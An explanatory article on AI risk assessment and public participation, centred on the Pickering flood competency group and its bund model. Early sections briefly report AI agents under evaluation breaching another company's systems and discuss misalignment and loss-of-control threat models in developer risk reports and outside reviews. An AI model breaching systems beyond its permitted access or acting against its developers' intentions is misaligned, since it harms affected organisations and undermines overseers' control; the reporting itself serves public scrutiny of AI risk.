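# Competency groups and public participation in AI risk assessment

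## How are AI risks assessed now, and by whom?

AI risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong with an artificial intelligence system, estimating how likely and how bad each outcome is, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. In late 2026, specialists do most of it: staff at the companies that build the systems, outside evaluators who examine the companies' claims, and panels of scientists who advise governments. Public participation involves people who lack specialist training or who would live with the consequences. It ranges from a public hearing to a competency group, a small team of scientists and local residents who investigate a disputed risk together for about a year. Researchers invented competency groups in 2007 to study flood risk in England, and none appears to have investigated an AI risk yet.

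### The steps in a simple case

Suppose a welfare agency buys a tool that scores every claim for benefits and flags the highest scores for a fraud check. Payment stops until a caseworker finishes the check, which takes about four weeks. (The figures that follow are illustrative.)

The agency first has to identify what could go wrong. The tool may flag honest claimants, miss fraudulent ones, or flag some groups more often than others. Caseworkers may come to trust the score over the case file. Whether these things can happen is a question of fact, but deciding which to list as harms also involves values. For example, someone must decide whether a humiliating interview counts as a harm if the claimant is then cleared, and whether to count people who stop claiming out of fear.

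The next step, estimating likelihood, is the most factual. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims a year are fraudulent, and a trial shows that the tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The tool would then flag 800 claims correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so about six in every seven people who lose a month's payment would have done nothing wrong. This step still involves a choice. If single parents seem to attract more false flags in the trial, but the sample is too small to be sure, the agency can treat the pattern as real or wait for more data, and the sensible course depends on which mistake it would rather make.

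Severity mixes fact and value more thoroughly. It is a fact that a missed month means inconvenience for a household with savings and unpaid rent for one without. But someone must judge how much unpaid rent, humiliation and money lost to fraud each matter before they can be put on a single scale.

Then the agency judges whether the risk is acceptable. It could raise the score at which the tool flags a claimant. The tool would then catch 500 frauds instead of 800 and wrongly flag 990 honest claimants instead of 4,950. That would spare 3,960 honest people but miss 300 more frauds, or about thirteen people spared for each additional fraud missed. More data would make these estimates more precise, but the agency would still have to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

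Last, the agency chooses measures. A trial can show whether a second caseworker would catch most of the false flags. But who should pay for that caseworker, and whether claimants should keep receiving money during the check, are again questions about what people owe one another.

Guidance for the most powerful systems follows the same sequence under slightly different names. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management for general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance, which is the rules and responsibilities that connect the other parts. Some writers use "assessment" more narrowly, for the scoring that follows identification. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) uses the word this way, and adds that current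 practice mostly scores likelihood and severity, an approach that came from safety engineering and finance. The acceptability step is the least developed. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Several overlapping terms describe the people around the welfare tool. Lay people have no professional training in the technology or hazard under assessment, though they may know a great deal about its setting. A caseworker who has read ten thousand claims is a lay person in machine learning, for example. Affected people are those a decision would harm or benefit, whether or not they use the system. They include claimants and taxpayers, neither of whom uses the tool. A software engineer who loses a job and claims benefits is affected but not lay. A stakeholder is a person or organisation with an interest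 in the decision, such as the tool's supplier, the ministry or a charity for claimants. Stakeholders often take part as spokespeople for a group, so an agency that has met the charity's policy officer has consulted a stakeholder but may not have heard from any claimants.

### Who does the work in late 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models are the first to assess their risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its second risk report in August 2026. The report runs to 186 pages and covers four threat models, or accounts of how catastrophe might come about, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. The company raised its risk rating for two of the four and rated none above "low". The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) is structured as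 a chain of eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

Outside evaluators exist partly because a company that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest. METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August report. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the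 July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

These reviews show that an outsider can disagree with a developer in public, but on the developer's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone, and the company could veto publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the November work, METR had far more access, including extensive non-public data, and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic used its right to redact, so the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the evaluators' highest-level conclusions about risk without most of the evidence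 they found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. That reason may well be sound, but the redactions leave everyone outside the two organisations to take a good deal on trust.

Expert panels are more independent of any one company. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. Civil-society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute had a formal role in reviewing drafts, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025 and which has 40 independent experts from all regions. Its preliminary report covered seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to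 Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel published its first thematic brief in September 2026, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It found that stopping this incident was no assurance that people can reliably control such agents, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel.

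None of these bodies would normally look at one agency's fraud tool. Most developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and Bengio and colleagues report that only a minority cover matters such as unlawful discrimination at scale. The agency or its supplier would have to assess the tool.

### The 2026 Delphi study

The broadest recent attempt to rank AI risks against one another is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The list came from an existing catalogue that had sorted 1,725 documented risks.

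To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant post (at an AI laboratory, a safety or governance organisation, a government AI agency, a think tank or a university) or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most panel members had both. The researchers recruited them through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Of the 211 who stated a region, 167 were in North America or Europe, 17 in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in Africa. About two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine people worked at the companies building the most advanced models. Men made up 68% of the panel.

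In the first round, in September 2025, participants rated risks and gave written reasons. In October, they saw the spread of the group's answers and the reasons behind them, without names, and could change any rating. They did the same in November with the October results. Anonymity is meant to stop people deferring to prominent participants or to the majority, and sharing reasons should clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently. 214 people completed all three rounds. They rated only risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

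For severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. An expert who put 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points on the five levels would be giving a 20% chance of catastrophe and an expected severity of 3.45 out of 5. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice: once for "business as usual", with no further measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity:

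| Risk | Expected severity, business as usual (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

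Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Pragmatic measures lowered the estimate for every risk, but none fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. When all the experts picked three top concerns from the whole list, their choices varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, and over-reliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked twentieth by severity.

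The percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the figures' weaknesses. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The averages agree with forecasting platforms only "within an order of magnitude", so where the survey gives 20%, the right figure could be 2%. The order within the top five means little, since 0.05 of a point separates first from fifth.

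The researchers also had to make value judgements in the severity scale before anyone answered. The scale puts a million deaths on the same level as a global collapse of democracy, though the researchers concede that the two may not be equivalent. It classes "clear to systemic discrimination" as minor harm, along with a financial loss of $10,000 to $1 million. A single parent whose payments had stopped because of a biased fraud score might have classed it differently. Six experts tested the scale in a pilot.

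The panel also rated seven groups for their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. It rated users of AI and "affected stakeholders" (consumers, employees and members of the public subject to AI decisions) as the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk, and companies that supply computing power and data as the least. It assigned responsibility mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while affected stakeholders scored 2 or 3 for responsibility. Among industries, information, finance and national security looked most exposed.

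So the panel was not made up of the people it judged most vulnerable. The experts use AI too, and some may have been harmed by an automated decision, but they qualified through their profession or publications, not through experience of harm. This design was reasonable for a study of expert opinion, but it limits what the results can settle. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, meaning better evidence could resolve it, and disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. Training in AI helps much more clearly with empirical questions than with normative ones. A low score for responsibility is also not a reason to leave affected people out, because the score concerns who should fix a risk, and the study did not ask who should have a say in assessing it.

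### Ways of involving other people

In a 1999 article on lay people and scientific knowledge, the French sociologist Michel Callon distinguished three forms of engagement between scientists and the public. Each rests on a different assumption about what lay people know.

Public education assumes that scientists have the knowledge and that lay people lack it. On this view, people distrust a technology because they misunderstand it, and the remedy is to explain it better. The welfare agency, for example, would publish a leaflet on how its fraud score works.

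In public debate, officials and scientists ask lay people for their views before deciding, on the assumption that lay people have local knowledge and values that experts miss. Its forms include hearings, consultations and citizens' assemblies. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery to mirror the population, and they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. An assembly might recommend how many wrongly stopped payments the agency should tolerate for each fraud it catches, but the analysts would still have produced the figures on their own.

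In the co-production of knowledge, which includes competency groups, scientists and lay people frame the problem and investigate it together. Callon drew on French patients' associations, in which people with muscular dystrophy and their families documented the disease and helped steer research into it. Claimants and analysts working this way would review flagged cases together, and might find that the tool treats an irregular income as a sign of fraud. That finding would change both the estimate of likelihood and how that likelihood is judged.

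The international reports on AI safety cover participation only briefly, and the newest edition covers it less than the one before. In January 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) stated that successful risk assessment requires "the participation of diverse perspectives", because the make-up of an evaluation team affects which harms it discovers and how it ranks them. The example was red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave badly to find its faults. That edition also set the conditions that organisers should respect participants, so as not to exploit them, and should make hard choices between incompatible values explicit.

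The February 2026 edition is more guarded. Bengio and colleagues list "impacted communities" among those who may have a role in risk management. Under the heading of expert consultation, they mention users and these communities as sources of insight into likely risks. They add that risk analysis is "often considered" more likely to identify risks when it includes such perspectives, which is a reported opinion rather than a measured effect. A change of scope may explain part of the difference. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability and drops bias and privacy, the two subjects a benefits claimant could tell an assessor most about.

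*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) finds that assessments of AI risk lack input from lay stakeholders, and that an emphasis on numbers can exclude the stories and experience of those affected. The 2026 safety report describes communities supplying insights and specialists carrying out the analysis, which is close to what Callon calls public debate.

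## What is a competency group, and how did the first one work?

A competency group has roughly a dozen members and chooses its questions as it goes. Residents take part while the scientists are still deciding what to study and how, which makes the group a form of what Callon calls co-production. In 2007, researchers from three English universities started the first group that included residents. It was based in Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire with a long history of floods.

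The name comes from a slightly earlier group in Belgium. *Running an Interdisciplinary Competency Group* (Stassart, 2008) describes its thirteen members, mostly researchers, who met in 2004 and 2005 to discuss the welfare of Belgian Blue cattle, a breed so heavily muscled that the cows need caesareans. The organisers tried to bring in a consumer association partway through, with limited success. The English team also borrowed several of the Belgian group's working principles, and added people who lived with the problem and a computer model that everyone in the group could use.

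### Slowing down

Both teams drew on Isabelle Stengers, a philosopher of science at the Free University of Brussels. Her 2005 essay, *The Cosmopolitical Proposal*, presents a proposal whose only test is whether it can "slow down" reasoning and so make people see a problem slightly differently. Stengers adds that the proposal has meaning only in concrete situations where practitioners are at work. It is therefore more like advice on how to behave when a problem seems already defined than a theory to apply to floods. For example, an engineer in a flooded town might ask how high a wall has to be. Slowing down would mean first asking why the answer should be a wall, which past floods went into the calculation, and who measured them.

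Flood science raises many such questions. Sarah Whatmore, the Oxford geographer who led the English project, explained why in *An introduction to the project*, written for the team's 2009 conference. Modellers know that their results are uncertain and depend on imperfect data. But engineering firms produce most official flood estimates with standard software, under contracts that specify the method, and the caveats become less prominent in the process. By the time residents see a flood map, it has "a misleading kind of certitude".

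Then a flood comes that does not fit the map. In Whatmore's example, residents ask why officials call a flood a once-in-a-century event when the town has had three in five years. It is a good question, because if each year had an independent 1% chance of such a flood, the chance of three in five years would be about 1 in 100,000. So either the estimate is wrong, the floods were of different sizes, or wet years come in clusters.

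Whatmore's team, following Stengers, saw disputes of this kind as a chance to produce knowledge, because people who have been flooded have both a motive to examine the official reasoning and information to test it with. Officials and scientists tend to treat such disputes as trouble to avoid. In *Environmental competency groups*, Lane, Bradley and colleagues (2008) argue that the two usual remedies, educating the public and consulting it, come too late to produce this knowledge because both begin after the modellers have made their predictions. Where the predictions clash with what residents know, trust has often broken down before either begins.

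This approach assumes that a dispute is at least partly about knowledge. If everyone in a town agreed on where the water came from but wanted different fields to flood, examining the models more closely would do little to settle the dispute.

### The rules for members

The Pickering group called itself the Ryedale Flood Research Group, after the surrounding district. The Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Making Space for People* (2008) lists four features that set competency groups apart from other kinds of participatory science:

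- They look at how people produce knowledge, as well as at the knowledge itself.
- They treat research as a collaboration in which the things involved, such as maps and models, make a difference along with the people.
- They bring academics and residents together over a long period, to build up knowledge and skills that belong to the whole group. These are the "competencies" of the name.
- They do not try to include representatives of existing stakeholder groups, and aim to create "new communities of knowledge" instead.

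The fourth, and most unusual, is that members may not act as spokespeople for a council, lobby group or residents' association, or stand in for a category of people such as farmers or pensioners. Landström, Whatmore and colleagues (2011), in *Coproducing flood risk knowledge*, explain that the method needs members who can change during the work, which is difficult for someone who represents people outside the room. For example, a delegate from a campaign for flood walls who came to think that walls were a mistake would have to choose between the evidence and the campaign.

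Stassart gives a related reason from the Belgian group, which is that a competency group works only if its members suspend their strategic interests and stop trying to manoeuvre one another into being wrong. The Belgian researchers also found that groups were often poorly represented. Organisations they interviewed frequently said they had left militant animal-welfare groups to represent consumers, and breeders thought their professional bodies tended to speak for the whole supply chain.

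The drawback of this rule is that eight volunteers who speak only for themselves have no mandate from their town. People who answer an advertisement may also differ from their neighbours in ways that matter. These limits do little harm to a finding about which stream carries the most water, because the finding is right or wrong whoever makes it. But a group of this kind has no standing to decide whose land to flood.

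Members had three further rules of conduct: they were to speak from their own experience rather than repeat received wisdom, to respect other points of view and treat disagreement as useful, and to learn together about both flooding and this way of working. Everyone could use the recordings, maps and documents the group collected, though any member could ask for an item to be withheld.

### Walls, money and distrust

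Pickering Beck is a small river that runs from the North York Moors through Pickering. After floods in 1999 and 2000, the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for managing flood risk in England, applied in August 2001 for permission to build flood walls along it. Residents objected that the walls would put some properties at greater risk and spoil the look of the town, and that the Agency had hardly consulted anyone. The Agency withdrew the plan and hired consultants, who compared eight options in 2003, including deepening the channel, digging a diversion tunnel and storing water upstream. They concluded that only walls would reduce the risk enough. The resulting scheme would have protected 51 homes and 13 businesses at a cost of about £6.7 million, but it ranked too low in the government's scoring system to get funding.

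Landström and colleagues describe the calculation behind such verdicts. Engineers first use a hydrological model to estimate how much water will come down a river in floods of different probabilities. They then use a hydraulic model to estimate where that water will spread, and put a price on the damage. Risk is probability multiplied by consequences, and a scheme must save more than it costs. As an illustration, a flood with a 2% chance in any year and £2 million of damage adds £40,000 a year to expected losses. A full appraisal would add up floods of every size, but a small town could still fail to justify a wall costing millions.

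The standard models also narrowed the choice of remedies. They treat everything upstream of a town as a single flow arriving at the edge of the modelled area. That is good enough for working out the height of a flood wall, but little help in deciding which stream a small dam should go on.

On 25 June 2007 Pickering flooded again. The Environment Agency counted about 48 flooded properties, and a local campaigner counted 70. At the end of July, protesters sandbagged the entrance of the town's memorial hall, where Agency officials had come to meet residents. Many people wanted the walls at once, others favoured smaller schemes, and one district councillor argued that it made no sense to spend millions before clearing the river. Feeling against the Agency was strong, and one local activist, who did not join the group, said that it "cannot be trusted."

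### How the group formed

The researchers had chosen the area well before the 2007 flood because they wanted a place with an ongoing dispute and a large rural area upstream. Their project, funded by the UK research councils, dated from 2003. In June 2007 Sue Bradley, an oral historian at Newcastle University, put up notices in shop windows, a supermarket and a doctor's surgery, asking for five local people to work with the team for a year. Two local newspapers also ran stories. The team offered recruits the chance to "make something together", but admitted that it did not know what, and made clear that it was not promising to solve the flood problem.

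The flood came two weeks after the notices went up and prompted many of the replies. Nineteen people replied, only two of them before the flood, and thirteen were interested in joining. One of the others wanted to nominate members on behalf of the organisation he worked for, which the rules did not allow. During July the researchers met each of the thirteen in person for at least an hour and a half. They had expected to work around Malton, a larger town nearby, but after these conversations they chose Pickering Beck and the neighbouring River Seven instead. Eight of the thirteen lived there and became the local members.

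Accounts of the research team's size differ, probably because they count different people as members. Whatmore gives five or six members for each of the project's two groups, and Landström and colleagues give six or seven. The Ryedale Flood Research Group names five academics as members and lists Bradley, who ran the meetings, and Gillian Willis, the administrator who filmed them, separately as support. Accounts of the number of meetings also differ. The summary of the group's own report gives seven, but the body gives six, dated from 11 September 2007 to 8 July 2008. Landström and colleagues also give six. The higher figure may include one of the group's extra gatherings, such as an evening at one member's home.

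The group met on Tuesday evenings, about every two months, in the same memorial hall that the protesters had sandbagged. Members found two hours too short, so later meetings were scheduled for three and still overran. Between meetings, Bradley visited each resident alone to hear complaints and suggestions they might not want to raise in front of everyone. All the academics and all but two of the residents came to every meeting.

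### From memories to maps

Everyone brought to the first meeting an object that reminded them of flooding, including photographs, press cuttings and a piece of flood-damaged carpet. The group then began a timeline of floods in Pickering, and members suggested using hydrological records, local histories and conversations with people outside the group. They soon learned that the town had flooded for centuries, with bad spells and quiet ones. This mattered for the official estimates, because a probability calculated from a quiet spell will be too low for a bad one.

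The researchers also had to make clear that they were not working for the Environment Agency. Residents asked whether the team had any connection with it, and carried on only once they heard that a research programme was funding the work and that there was no formal link. Landström and colleagues treat this as a condition of the whole experiment. Residents associated flood science with the agency that had failed to protect them, and they would have felt the same distrust towards scientists who seemed to belong to it.

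In November the group worked with large printed maps on which the Agency had marked the areas liable to flood. The members split into two smaller groups and corrected the outlines, comparing and disputing their memories of where the water had reached. They then added to the maps any measure they thought might help, without worrying about cost or engineering. The two ideas that stood out were holding water back in the hills with small, cheap dams and looking after the river better by dredging it and cutting back vegetation.

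The consultants had considered both in 2003, but they had modelled upstream storage as one or two large reservoirs. The Ryedale Flood Research Group later complained that earlier studies had placed the storage on a tributary that contributed little to floods in Pickering. Nobody had tested the effect of many small dams in the places that contributed most to the flooding.

### The model the scientists had planned

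Two members of the research team, Stuart Lane and Nick Odoni, were experts in computer models of rivers. They had arrived planning to use an existing model called CRUM2D, which uses physics to simulate each step of rain's movement across a landscape and into the soil. They hoped to show that if the land upstream soaked up more rain, less water would flow into the beck at the height of a flood. They had gathered maps of soil, rainfall, land use and elevation, and were still struggling with the format of the rainfall data when the group turned to small dams.

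CRUM2D could not represent small dams without new code. It also had to simulate 100 days of weather before its results became usable, but the group cared about only a few days around a flood.

The modellers had meanwhile written a much simpler program, meant only as a teaching aid to give residents a "feel for numbers". It started from one square on a grid of the landscape, such as the square containing a river gauge, and worked uphill to find all the land that drained to that point. It then simulated an inch of rain falling on ground that was already wet. Because the program traced water square by square, the modellers could add dams to it, and over the winter they turned it into what became known as the bund model.

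### How the bund model worked out storage

A bund here is a low earth embankment across a stream and its floodplain, with an opening at the bottom. In ordinary weather the whole stream passes through the opening. When the flow is more than the opening can carry, the extra water backs up behind the embankment and forms a temporary pond. If the pond fills, water spills over the top and runs on to the next bund.

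To work out how much water a bund could hold, the modellers started from a grid of ground heights and followed these steps:

1. They found the square where the proposed bund would cross the stream, and marked the squares on either side that would form its wall.
2. They raised the ground height in all those squares to the height of the top of the bund, which turned the valley behind it into a hollow.
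3. They ran a pit-filling algorithm, a procedure that fills a hollow with imaginary water until it is about to spill over the lowest point on its rim. This gave the surface and extent of the full pond.
4. They subtracted the original ground height from the height of the water surface in every flooded square, which gave the depth of water there. Adding up the depths and multiplying by the area of a square gave the volume.

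The volume stored is V = A × Σ(s − zᵢ), where A is the area of one grid square, s is the height of the pond's surface, and zᵢ is the ground height in each flooded square.

As an invented example, suppose each square measures 20 metres by 20, or 400 square metres, and the pond covers four squares to depths of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres. The depths add up to 5 metres, so the bund holds 2,000 cubic metres. If the stream carries 3 cubic metres a second and the opening lets through 2, the remaining 1 fills the pond in about 33 minutes. One such bund would hardly matter to a town downstream, but ten could absorb the same surplus for about five and a half hours, which may be long enough for the worst of a flood to pass.

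The opening in the bund matters as much as the wall, because it lets moderate flows through and saves the storage for the peak. A solid dam would fill during the first hours of rain and have no room left when the peak arrived.

The model was crude by the standards of hydrology. It assumed the ground was already saturated, so rain ran straight off the surface. The modellers thought this reasonable for extreme floods, and later confirmed that it had been nearly true in June 2007. The first version could handle bunds only in a fixed order along connected stretches of stream, and could not yet calculate how quickly water travelled. But it was fast enough to use in a meeting. The modellers had spent much of their time speeding it up, because at first they had to find and mark the squares by hand for each trial.

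### Placing dams on a laptop

On 22 January 2008 the group tried the model on laptops. Members moved a white cross across the map to place a bund, then chose its height. The program gave a rough cost, and members could see whether a set of bunds would hold back enough water to make a difference in Pickering.

Residents supplied much of what the model lacked. They knew which tributary mattered and which one was "a very insignificant bit". They knew that the high ground in Farndale was mostly sheep pasture, where two or three days under water would do little damage to the silage. Hill farmers might welcome payment for the flooding, they added, because "the moor fellas aren't earning a lot of money". They also pointed out that the tracks of the North Yorkshire Moors Railway limited where a bund could go. Working with the model helped residents remember other details, such as the bales of wool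 that part of the railway rests on.

In a conventional study, engineers consider practical limits like these at the end, after modelling their options. The Ryedale Flood Research Group argues that considering them at the start saves the effort of modelling schemes that could never go ahead. The examples support this to some extent. A hydrologist with enough time could have found out about the railway and the sheep, but would have had to know to ask about them.

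Members questioned the results, asking what would happen if a bund burst and who would compensate the landowners. They also saw that delaying the water from one stream might make it reach the main river at the same time as the flood from another, worsening flooding downstream. A majority eventually agreed that upstream storage might reduce the risk at relatively low cost.

After this meeting the modellers gave up CRUM2D for the group's work because they could not adapt it to the group's questions in the time available. "We let the science question be framed by the competency group," one of them said. Landström and colleagues regard this as an important break with the course the scientists had expected to follow. When the modellers presented the approach at an international conference, some of the audience objected that only knowledge based on physics belonged in a hydrological model. The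 two men defended their approach, which they called "knowledge-theoretic", in *Knowledge-theoretic models in hydrology* (2010). In this approach, the modeller starts with everything that people know about a place, including what nobody has measured, and builds only what that knowledge shows to be necessary.

### The overgrown river and the altered gauge

The group's other idea needed no new model, and members were willing to use standard software to test it. At the fourth meeting, in March, they watched a video that one of them had made of the vegetation choking local rivers. Another resident had photographed the channels systematically. The group compared these pictures with a standard picture book that engineers use to estimate Manning's n, a number for how much a channel's roughness slows the water. In May they entered their estimates into HEC-RAS, a modelling package from the US Army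 Corps of Engineers, and tried the effects of dredging and cutting back the vegetation. They found that vegetation and sediment could be adding significantly to local flood risk.

The residents' most telling contribution came at about the same time. The modellers had gone back to the earlier consultants' reports and found figures that seemed to contradict their assumption about the size of the 2007 flood peak. If the reports were right, the bund model might be wrong. When the modellers took the problem to the group in May, the residents knew that a local farmer had altered the stretch of river the estimates came from, and this resolved the modellers' concern.

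Here a resident's knowledge settled a technical question about data, which is a stronger result than a useful suggestion about where to dig. But this is one incident, reported by Landström and colleagues, who were all members of the research team and had an interest in the method's success. They had recordings of every meeting to work from, and they acknowledge that the bund model might have failed its checks.

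### Compared with ordinary participatory modelling

Participatory modelling, in which researchers and stakeholders build a computer model together to support a decision, was already an established practice in environmental management in 2007. Landström and colleagues compare their group with a nine-month participatory modelling project on the Baixo Guadiana, a river basin in Portugal.

The Portuguese project centred on three workshops. At the first, 57 stakeholder representatives defined the problem and drew a diagram of how its parts affected one another. The researchers then reported the preliminary results. At the second, 17 representatives helped design a simulation model with 91 variables. The researchers then wrote the equations, collected data and tested the model. At the third, 20 representatives saw the model run under different policies, discussed the outcomes and drafted recommendations.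 The researchers later trained some of them to use the model.

Much of this resembles Pickering. In both places, specialists did the programming between meetings and participants influenced what the model contained. The Portuguese stakeholders also helped define the problem, so it would be an overstatement to say that only a competency group lets outsiders frame the science.

Attendance in Portugal fell by two-thirds after the first workshop, and those who came spoke for institutions or interests, whereas the Pickering group kept the same thirteen members throughout, each speaking only for themselves. This gave the Pickering members time to learn how the model worked and to find fault with it. They also used the model to investigate during a meeting, before its makers had finished changing it. The scientists in Pickering gave up the model they had come to use, whereas participatory modellers,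 according to Landström and colleagues, adapt their methods to include local knowledge but do not question the role of science itself.

Participatory modelling also has a more direct route to decision-makers, because it brings stakeholders into an existing decision process. The Pickering researchers deliberately worked outside that process. This won the residents' trust, but it left the group with no official role, so it would have to persuade the Environment Agency from outside.

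### The October 2008 report

The idea of making something for other people to use had come up at several meetings, and at the last one, in July, the group planned a report and a public event. By then, according to Lane, Odoni and colleagues, the work was "as much about creating a new public" that could break a political deadlock as about finding the solution. To prepare, some members had held a reading session on the Agency's plans and the consultants' report so that they could argue with officials about the details.

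About 200 people came to the event in October 2008, where they could see the bund model at work. The group published its report on 28 October. Its main finding was that a few small bunds in suitable places upstream could significantly reduce the flood risk in Pickering. The report records this as a majority view, held along with doubts about whether the scheme was feasible. Nobody had yet validated the bund model in the conventional scientific way. The group recommended that the Environment Agency explore the option and check whether delaying one stream would worsen floods elsewhere. It also asked officials to treat withdrawing river maintenance as an active intervention, and to assess its effect on flooding as they would for any other scheme.

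The Ryedale Flood Research Group said its research cost less than £110,000. It compared this with the more than £750,000 that, according to local press reports, had been spent in earlier years on exploring flood schemes for Pickering, and concluded that participatory science could be a cheaper way to look for solutions. The comparison is suggestive at best. The £750,000 is a newspaper figure, and the earlier work had produced a costed scheme for named parts of the town. The group's research produced a promising idea and a model that still had to be tested, and it relied on eight residents who volunteered their evenings.

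## Did the flood groups reduce risk, and has the method worked elsewhere?

Pickering is better protected against floods than it was in 2007, thanks to a scheme that grew partly out of the competency group's work. It is hard to say how much of that protection came from the group's work, because foresters and engineers changed the proposal substantially before building anything. Researchers have since run groups in three other places, with no measured effect on flood or drought risk so far.

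### From a briefing to a finished scheme

The group approached the Environment Agency before the public saw its work. Members agreed to brief the Agency in June 2008, according to *News & Events*, a page on the research project's website. Fortunately, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) was then inviting bids for projects to show whether changes in land management could reduce flooding downstream. Pickering Beck became a candidate in August, and Forest Research, the Forestry Commission's research agency, led the bid. By the time of the exhibition on 28 October, the final version was only weeks from submission, so the exhibition did not start the bid, though it may have won it local support. The University of Oxford's *Engaging communities in flood risk science and management*, a submission to the national assessment of university research, instead states that the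 exhibition and its press coverage led to the bid.

Defra chose the project, Slowing the Flow, as one of three in spring 2009, and a resident from the group joined the team that delivered it. *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* (Nisbet, Roe and colleagues, 2015) puts Defra's costs at £247,000 for the first phase and £235,000 for the second. In July 2010 Ryedale District Council agreed to spend £800,000 on two embankments, but the plans had stalled by 2011, when a BBC headline cited by the Royal Geographical Society (2016) read "Pickering flood plans on hold as costs more than double". The council found more money in March 2013, and the Environment Agency finished a single storage area in September 2015, seven years after the exhibition.

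Across the moors, farms and forests of Pickering Beck and the neighbouring River Seven, the partners built 167 leaky log dams, blocked drains and gullies with 187 dams of baled heather, and planted 44 hectares of trees. Closer to the town, a concrete structure narrows the beck so that floodwater spills onto 30 hectares of pasture, where a low clay bank can hold 120,000 cubic metres of it. The scheme was meant to cut the chance of flooding in Pickering in any year from 25% to 4%.

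In a later case study, also titled *Slowing the Flow at Pickering*, Nisbet, Thomas and Roe (2020) give a total cost of about £4 million, including £2.7 million for the clay bank. They estimate that the scheme protects 40 to 50 properties, which makes the cost £80,000 to £100,000 per property. The flood walls that had failed to get funding would have cost about £105,000 per property, so the saving was smaller than the group's talk of cheap dams might suggest. The comparison is rough because the prices are years apart and the newer figure includes research and work in the next valley.

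### Boxing Day 2015

The scheme had its first serious test within four months, when 50 millimetres of rain fell on the area over 36 hours at Christmas 2015. York suffered major flooding, but Pickering escaped. According to Forest Research, some people credited the scheme, while others pointed out that Pickering had had less rain than other places.

The partnership that had built the scheme asked its own hydrologists to assess its effect. They used rain gauges to work out how much rain had fallen, compared the storm with earlier ones to judge whether it would normally have caused a flood, and estimated the flows in the river. The partnership published the results in April 2016, along with a government press release, *Slowing the Flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding*. The hydrologists concluded that the scheme had reduced the flood peak by 15 to 20%, about half of it due to the storage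 area and half to the measures upstream. They were fairly certain that this had kept a few homes and the town's museum from flooding.

The small number of buildings fits how the beck floods. At about 12 cubic metres a second, water enters around six properties in the Beck Isle area, where the museum stands. Above 15, it spreads across the town and enters 50 or more. If the flow peaked just below 12 that day, a cut of 15 to 20% means it would otherwise have reached 14 or 15, enough to flood Beck Isle but not the rest of the town.

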